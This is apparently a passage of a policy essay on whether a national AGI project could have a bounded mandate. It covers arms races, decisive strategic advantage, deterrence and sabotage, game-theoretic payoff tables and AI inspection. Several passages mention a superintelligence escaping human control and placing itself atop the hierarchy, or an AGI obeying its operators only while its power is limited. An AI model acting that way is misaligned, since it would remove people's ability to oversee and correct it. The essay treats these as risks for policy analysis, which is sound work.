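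A state that won an AI race could still have enemies at home. Amadori and colleagues think it unclear whether the winner could keep its own society stable. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might put itself at the top of the hierarchy. The state would then have eliminated the danger from its rivals without becoming secure.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

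*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, made a well-known argument for seeking a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner compared the effect of superintelligence with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had a 20- or 30-year technological lead over Iraq. In a ground war that lasted 100 hours, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive.

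He thought such a lead would be enough "even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The Gulf War is weak evidence for this claim because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition never had to decide whether it could safely enter the capital of a nuclear-armed state.

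Aschenbrenner's stated motive was defensive. He wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and that he did "not know the intentions" of the Chinese Communist Party. Katzke and Futerman observe that advocates of racing generally argue this way, saying that the United States must stop an adversary from getting a decisive advantage first. Aschenbrenner also wanted time for safety, arguing that the United States could pause for six months to make sure it could control its AI if it had a two-year lead, but not if its lead was only two months.

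Aschenbrenner's motive was defensive, but his policy fits offensive realism. Mearsheimer's great powers have the same motive, and they act on it as Aschenbrenner recommended, by becoming so strong that their rivals' intentions no longer matter. A defensive realist would look for a level of AI that made the United States safe while China kept its own. Aschenbrenner doubted that any such level existed, since a country months behind might be "permanently left behind". He thought an early arms control treaty would be too easy to break.

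He did propose a way to end the race. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal in which China accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence and the United States shared the peaceful benefits and promised not to interfere in Chinese affairs. But he modeled the deal on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he described as depending ultimately on American military power, so the United States would still have to keep new challengers from emerging. China would also have to trust a promise from a state it could no longer resist, and Mearsheimer would point out that a later president might break that promise.

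Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would get that far. They write that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not launch a preventive war before the United States had superintelligence. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power within the United States. The timing of the offer is also awkward, because China would learn that it was about to lose just when it had its last chance to attack.

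### Could any state get a decisive advantage?

James Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to enable one nuclear power to conquer another. In a chapter of the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If he is right, even enormous economic growth from AI would not make such a conquest possible.

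To escape this condition with a first strike, a state would have to find submarines, trucks carrying missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, and destroy them at about the same time. Suppose a rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 99% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 18% |
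| 99.99% | 2% |

An attacker would want to know which row it was in, but it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The chances of destroying each submarine may also not be independent, since one mistaken assumption about the rival's submarines could leave them all intact.

The rival can also make the attack harder by building decoys, moving its weapons at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon reports a suggestion that if AI made it easy to find submarines in the ocean, the nuclear powers could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no enemy could hunt them. Even a near-perfect missile defense would not be enough, because a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory beforehand, as traffickers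 already do with drugs.

These measures take time, so Aschenbrenner could reply that if superintelligence arrived within months, a rival that waited for proof of the danger might respond too late. This is only a partial reply, because states can take many of the precautions now, and they already keep their nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks. Fearon concedes that the measures states take to protect their deterrents could be risky as well as expensive. The more extreme ones would create new dangers, and few people would feel safer if governments hid nuclear bombs in one another's cities.

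Another reply is that nobody can know what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon responds that if we may imagine any ability physics allows, the threats are endless and there is no defense against them. He thinks racing for such powers would then make little sense, because no government could be trusted with them. He also admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash a country's leaders.

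The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right. It does not make a decisive advantage likely, but a modest chance of one might be enough for an offensive realist state to want it and to fear that a rival would get it first. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, stresses that what leaders believe about AGI may matter as much as what it can do. If a government believes a decisive advantage is possible when it is not, its project would be pursuing an end point it could never reach, and the project's mandate would be as open-ended as in the gradual case.

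### Smaller gains, and gains that leak

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) expects the first country with AGI to gain less on ordinary battlefields than people suppose. Weisiger's example is the German victory over France in 1940. The German plan depended on the Allies failing to notice the main attack in time, and if they had noticed, the German army might have been cut off. A superintelligent general might have found the best plan available, but it would still have been risky.

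Weisiger adds that in Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even simple nets. A military that used AGI would also lose equipment quickly and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced it. AI short of AGI should provide many of the benefits of faster decisions, so a rival slightly behind might already have them.

He doubts that even a nuclear monopoly would bring hegemony, since the United States could not impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan or Iraq. The American monopoly from 1945 to 1949 gives his view some support, because it did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe, although the United States had few bombs for much of that period. But a hegemon, in Mearsheimer's sense, needs only to be the sole great power. A state might be able to disarm China without being able to govern it, so the failed occupations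 are better evidence that a hegemon's power would have limits than that hegemony is impossible.

A state can also lose its lead if its secrets leak or are stolen. Arguing for better security, Aschenbrenner wrote that someone could explain the key ideas behind an advanced AI in a one-hour call, and that a spy who stole a copy of an automated AI researcher could let China begin an intelligence explosion of its own. Rendall and colleagues mention other analysts who conclude that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

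Whether the mandate would stay bounded depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a rival always steals the leader's best AI but needs three months to steal and deploy it. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is never more than about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI stays 8 times as capable until progress slows. Theft would therefore make a gradual race even harder to finish, but it might not prevent a decisive advantage during a very fast one.

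### Would rivals sabotage the attempt?

Even if a decisive advantage were technically possible, other states might not let anyone acquire it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a bid for AI dominance threatens every other state's survival, whether it succeeds or the state loses control of its AI, so rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert operations to spoil a model's training, then turn to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers. If every government expected this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading AI powers' situation.

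Like Mearsheimer, they start from roughly the view that states with no central authority above them try to preserve their relative power. MAIM is in effect a form of balancing against a state near the least secure part of Fiammenghi's curve, where it frightens every other state but cannot yet defeat them.

The historical precedents are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but it only delayed the program, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

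Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a project. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless. But they add that either country might accept the risk if its rival was clearly about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Either would be most likely to do so once an intelligence explosion was visible, when there might be little time to act.

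In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think successful deterrence would have an important advantage over a race because it would slow both sides. But they warn that the threat of sabotage may not stay limited. If AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, rivals could only threaten missile attacks, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that dangerously unstable.

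Fear of losing control of the AI might restrain a project even if its rivals did nothing. In a comment on the forum post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AGI may obey its operators only while they limit its power. He imagined officials repeatedly accepting another 5 percent risk of catastrophe to keep up with a rival. Ten such steps would bring the total risk to 40 percent. A rational state that put survival first should stop once its own AI was more dangerous than its rivals. But officials would have to make that judgment under pressure and without reliable numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a large risk to avoid falling behind.

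### A pause is not an end point

If offensive realism is right, deterrence can stop a national AGI project without satisfying the government behind it. Suppose a government values global hegemony at 100, its present position at 60, and a failed attempt at 20. It should try only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. If its rivals could stop four attempts out of five, the chance is 20 percent, so it waits. If it then moves its data centers underground, so that rivals could stop only two out of five, the chance rises to 60 percent and it goes ahead, even though its goals haven't changed.

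A government in this position would use the pause to make sabotage harder. Mueller lists several ways for a state to protect its AGI development from attack, including hardening its facilities, hiding them and threatening retaliation. Each would also make it easier to resume a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve deterrence by making their data centers more transparent, but a state that was only waiting for a better chance would have good reason to resist this.

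Rivals could not easily tell a project that had stopped because it was deterred from one that had finished its work, since both might have stopped training larger models. The project's spending would be better evidence. A government that was content with its AI could let inspectors into its data centers and move its best researchers to other work, while one that was merely deterred would want to keep the team together and start moving its facilities underground.

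## Would the mandate stay bounded if defensive realism is right?

A defensive realist would expect some governments to be content with the AI they have, because beyond some point more of it would do little to make their countries safer. Whether a national AGI project could reach that point depends mostly on whether superintelligence can give anyone a decisive advantage. If it cannot, a government can make its networks and nuclear forces hard to attack and then cut the project back to maintenance. If it can, even a government that wants only security has a reason to race, since a rival that built it first could take that security away.

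In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there is no GDP race because a race needs a finish line. They think a decisive advantage would be the finish line in AI, and they doubt that anything else would be. If no such advantage were possible, a country that fell behind could catch up later, so falling behind would be much less frightening.

### A defensive reason to race

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they grant its advocates the premises that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that defensive realism is right. They then ask what a rational government would do.

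In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which could end humanity. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China might lose control too, or it might have the United States at its mercy, and the American government considers these outcomes equally bad. The United States therefore builds, because that halves the chance of disaster, even though it would have been content if nobody had built superintelligence.

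Fairly small changes reverse the choice. In the table, losing control counts as a harm of 100, and each figure is the average harm the government expects.

| Change to the example | Build now | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Building also brings a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war | 23.5 | 20 |
| An agreement cuts the chance that China builds to 5 percent | 10 | 5 |
| A year's delay cuts the American risk of losing control to 4 percent, with a 3 percent chance that China builds meanwhile | 10 | 6.9 |
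| Chinese domination is only a quarter as bad as losing control, and China has the same 10 percent risk of losing control | 10 | 6.5 |

Katzke and Futerman emphasize the risk of war. They think a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the state would have no need to. The state might keep its project secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety work. They also cite a war game about AI races in which states that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, though players in a game risk much less than governments do.

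The row about delay matters most for a project's mandate, because a government that waits a year for safety reasons still plans to build.

The 20 percent figure also depends partly on what the United States does. If China reasons the same way, it will build once it thinks the United States is more likely to build than China is to lose control. If both governments put their own risk of losing control at 10 percent, each will build once it thinks the other is more than 10 percent likely to. If they put it at 30 percent, each will hold off until it thinks the other is more than 30 percent likely to build. By lowering this risk, better safety techniques could therefore make both governments readier to build.

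This complicates a proposal from Rendall and colleagues, who want countries to share solutions to the problem of controlling AI. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing solutions would make any superintelligence China built less dangerous to Americans, but it might also remove one of China's reasons not to build one. The proposal is still sensible if China would probably build one anyway.

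### How much trust does restraint require?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that neither build superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They illustrate it with a table of payoffs, but two of the figures seem to have changed places in print. The published table gives 2 to a state that holds back while the other races, and 0 to a state that races alone. On those figures holding back would be better whatever the other state did, and there would be no dilemma. With the 2 and the 0 exchanged, the payoffs fit their description:

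| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Let *t* be the probability that the other state holds back. A state that holds back can expect 10*t*, and a state that races can expect 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*. Holding back is better if *t* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. A government that thinks its rival is probably cheating could therefore still do best by keeping its side of the agreement. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

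But the threshold is this low only because the payoff from racing alone is so small. If that payoff were 5, a state would need trust of about 17 percent, and if it were 9, 50 percent. Above 10, no amount of trust would be enough, because a state would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would not. The trust dilemma then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An offensive realist might well choose a payoff above 10, since a state that raced alone and won could become a hegemon. A defensive realist who expects the winner to face war, an uncontrollable AI or a coup at home would choose a much lower figure.

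Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind. Its payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing, and 0 for holding back alone. Because they think a race is more dangerous and a decisive advantage less likely than the advocates suppose, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for mutual racing to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in a narrow sense, because on their revised figures a state certain that its rival will hold back does equally well either way, and a state with any doubt does better to race. They warn readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, but the order of the payoffs matters. A state with some doubt can do better by holding back only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint.

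Another questionable number in Katzke and Futerman's table is the 0 for a state that holds back alone, just 1 less than it gets if both race. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a state at the total mercy of an adversary has suffered the worst possible outcome. If the number were −50 instead, a state would need to be more than 86 percent confident that its rival will hold back before holding back became the better choice.

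Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is just as likely to end in disaster. If mutual racing is also worth −50, any trust at all is enough to justify restraint, because a state whose rival races does no better by racing too. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a state improves its chances by joining a race that its rival has already begun. Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint is strong if joining would barely help, and much weaker if it would probably save the state from domination.

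### AI in Jervis's four worlds

Jervis's four worlds differ in whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether offensive preparations look different from defensive ones. Different kinds of AI fit different worlds, and so do different guesses about superintelligence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Superintelligence could disarm a rival, and companies could build it in ordinary commercial data centers | AI mainly helps states protect their networks, but the same models can also find ways into other people's |
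| **Preparations look different** | Superintelligence could disarm a rival, but only a huge and recognizable project could build it | Nuclear deterrents survive whatever AI can do, and military AI carries marks that inspectors can check |

In the bottom-right cell, a national AGI project could have a bounded mandate, much like a state with enough missile submarines. It would build the defenses it needed and stop. In the top-right cell, it could also finish, though its rivals might misread its actions and it would have to renew its defenses from time to time.

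Katzke and Futerman's assumptions imply that superintelligence would make aggression advantageous, but that other states could see it coming. States content with the status quo could then agree not to build superintelligence, as long as they monitored one another. If states could not see aggression coming, even those content with the status quo would have reason to race.

### Does AI favor attack or defense?

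Nobody can test what a superintelligence would do to a nuclear deterrent, so most of the current evidence comes from cyber operations, where attackers have gained a great deal in a short time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people tried hacking exercises using August 2025 chatbots. Even technical users with eight hours found the harder exercises very difficult. People with no expertise can now solve all of them if they can install an AI coding agent.

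Britain's AI Security Institute builds mock networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI can break into them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the institute's most difficult range. A government that defined adequate defense by a fixed test would probably have to keep writing new tests.

Defenders can also give attackers useful information when they repair their software, because programmers often publish a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim.

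The best evidence on the other side comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their own software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The American companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent.

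That fall does not necessarily mean that attackers have lost anything. If a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, the share is 1.4 percent. If it later discloses 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.5 percent. Mosk finds that the number of exploited flaws did not change. He thinks the companies were finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. If so, the benefit may come later, when attackers look for those flaws and find them gone.

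Mosk's study also measures only what happens when defenders have a better model than almost everyone else, not when both sides have the same one. A Chinese official could reasonably see the project as a threat. American companies had removed flaws that the model found in their software, and the same model could find flaws in Chinese software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic provided it only for defensive work, but Chinese officials would have to trust that this was true.

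The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It expects AI to favor attackers in the near term, because they can use it to find and exploit a flaw in a few quick steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems without breaking them, which is harder to speed up. Over a longer period defenders might gain the advantage, because they can see their whole networks and AI could help them search and repair them continuously. But there is no accepted way to measure how good AI is at attack or defense, so a government could not easily tell when the advantage had shifted.

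Whether the mandate stays bounded probably depends largely on how quickly flaws are repaired. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* warns that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws while repairs lag behind. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged company boards to adapt within months instead of years. The companies Mosk studied kept up, but they are among the richest in the world, and he could not observe when their customers installed the repairs. A hospital running old software, for example, may be no safer until it installs the fix its supplier has published.

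The offense-defense balance can differ from country to country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the balance depends on whether AI cuts costs faster for attackers or for defenders, and that well-resourced defenders may gain while weaker states fall further behind. The United States could therefore be reasonably safe while a country without access to the best models is not.

Cyber operations may also be a poor guide to other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that finds that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and it warns that AI may increase that advantage. A vaccine takes longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

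None of this shows that cyberattacks threaten the survival of a great power that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. For a defensive realist, an attacker's advantage in cyber operations is a good reason to keep paying for better defenses, but a much weaker reason to race to superintelligence unless attackers could also reach the systems that control nuclear weapons.

### Can outsiders recognize a superintelligence project?

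Katzke and Futerman accept that states could not control AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical. They think states could control a superintelligence project, because it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites could watch being built, filled with chips that outsiders could identify. Nobody would depend on superintelligence yet, so a ban would not disrupt the economy. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could add to the satellite evidence.

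This claim and the view of Rendall and colleagues that AI is hard to count and its abilities hard to measure are partly about different things, though they seem to conflict. Satellites can count data centers but cannot show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model, or how capable that model is. Suppose a one-gigawatt data center uses four fifths of its electricity to serve customers. If the company that runs it later uses four fifths for training instead, the building will look the same from above.

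The difficulty is greater because the companies that aim at AGI sell each model while they work on the next, so an inspector looking for a superintelligence project would have trouble telling where ordinary product development ended. Katzke and Futerman's claim would be more convincing if governments had moved this research into separate laboratories, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

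Inspectors could learn more by going inside, but the inspected state might refuse, because an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets the rival could use. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman, who take the problem from their work, suggest that states could reduce it by not training superintelligence in the same places where they run military AI.

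Vaynman herself is less hopeful about AI. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, she and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors of a general-purpose AI model might have to examine its algorithms and training data, and so learn a good deal about the country's industry and weapons. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

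Vaynman and Volpe think governments could choose to make military AI easier to recognize. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack and kept the space rockets above ground, where they could carry larger loads. This made the two easy to tell apart, though neither country did it to help inspectors. States could similarly run military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or build in marks that civilian models lack. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to agree on such standards.

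Such marks would help inspectors tell a military drone from a delivery drone, but they might not reveal a superintelligence project. A company could build superintelligence as a research tool, with no military markings, and its government could take it over later. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim otherwise, since they expect AGI to spread through the economy as electricity did, without giving any state a lasting lead.

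The more confident a government must be in its rival's restraint before it will hold back itself, the better inspections need to be. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has a secret project, and inspectors who would find 80 percent of such projects find nothing. The government can then be 83 percent confident that its rival is holding back. That is far more than the 11 percent that Katzke and Futerman's payoffs require, but less than the 86 percent it would need if being left behind were as bad as they elsewhere suggest. Inspectors who would find 90 percent of secret projects would raise its confidence to 91 percent, which is enough in both cases. Nobody knows whether current methods could achieve either rate, because no state has yet tried to inspect another's AI projects in this way.

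### When would the work of stopping a rival be finished?

A government that wants only security may give its project the purely negative aim of preventing any rival from reaching superintelligence first. This sounds modest because the government is not seeking to dominate anyone. Two rivals can both achieve this aim if neither builds superintelligence.

If the government pursues the aim by racing, it can permanently satisfy the mandate's literal wording by winning. But it wanted to be first because it feared what a rival could do with superintelligence, and a rival that finished a year later might be nearly as frightening. The government would then have to stay ahead or stop the rival from finishing, so a defensive motive would have led it to the same open-ended task that an offensive realist would expect.

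If it pursues the aim by preventing its rival from building, it succeeds only until the rival can start again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the threat of sabotage could do more than slow AI down, because algorithms and chips would keep improving. If a superintelligence took a million advanced chips to build today, and that number halved every year, it would take about a thousand in ten years. A government can watch for a building that holds a million chips, but a thousand would fit in a corner of an ordinary data center. Katzke and Futerman concede that spreading training over many sites would also make control harder.

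A government could still shrink its project if it knew it would have enough time to react to a rival's cheating. It might plan to reopen its laboratory and finish before the rival did. Two states cannot both rely on this plan. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the months each would need to build superintelligence after restarting, and *N* the months it takes to notice that the other has restarted. The first state is safe only if *B*₂ > *N* + *B*₁, and the second only if *B*₁ > *N* + *B*₂. Adding these gives 0 > 2*N*, which is impossible because *N* cannot be negative. Each state would need a lead over the other, so a goal that seemed compatible with a rival's safety would be incompatible with it.

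Both states can be safe if they plan to stop a cheater instead of overtaking it. Neither would need a superintelligence project of its own if a new one would take 18 months, and the other side could detect it in 3 months and halt it in another 6 through sanctions, threats or sabotage. But each would have to be confident that the other could not halt its legitimate AI industry in the same way, or threaten to do so to extract concessions.

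Before a government could close its project on these terms, inspectors would have to do more than confirm that the rival's laboratory was empty. They would need to account for the rival's advanced chips, know how it was using its largest data centers, and estimate how quickly it could resume from whatever models and research it had kept. The last task may be the hardest. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare the records of its uranium plants with the uranium that remained. But a state that promised to delete a nearly finished model could keep a copy on a few disks, and inspectors would find no material missing.

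The same would have to be true of every other state able to build superintelligence, and of any company that could build it without its government knowing. An agreement between the United States and China would not let either close its project if a third country could buy the chips and hire the researchers.

Inspectors would also have to repeat their work as the technology changed. If better algorithms cut the time needed to build superintelligence from 18 months to 8, while detecting and stopping a project still took 9 months, the arrangement would no longer protect either side. Both governments would then have to detect cheating sooner, stop it faster, or consider reopening their own projects, even if neither had cheated.
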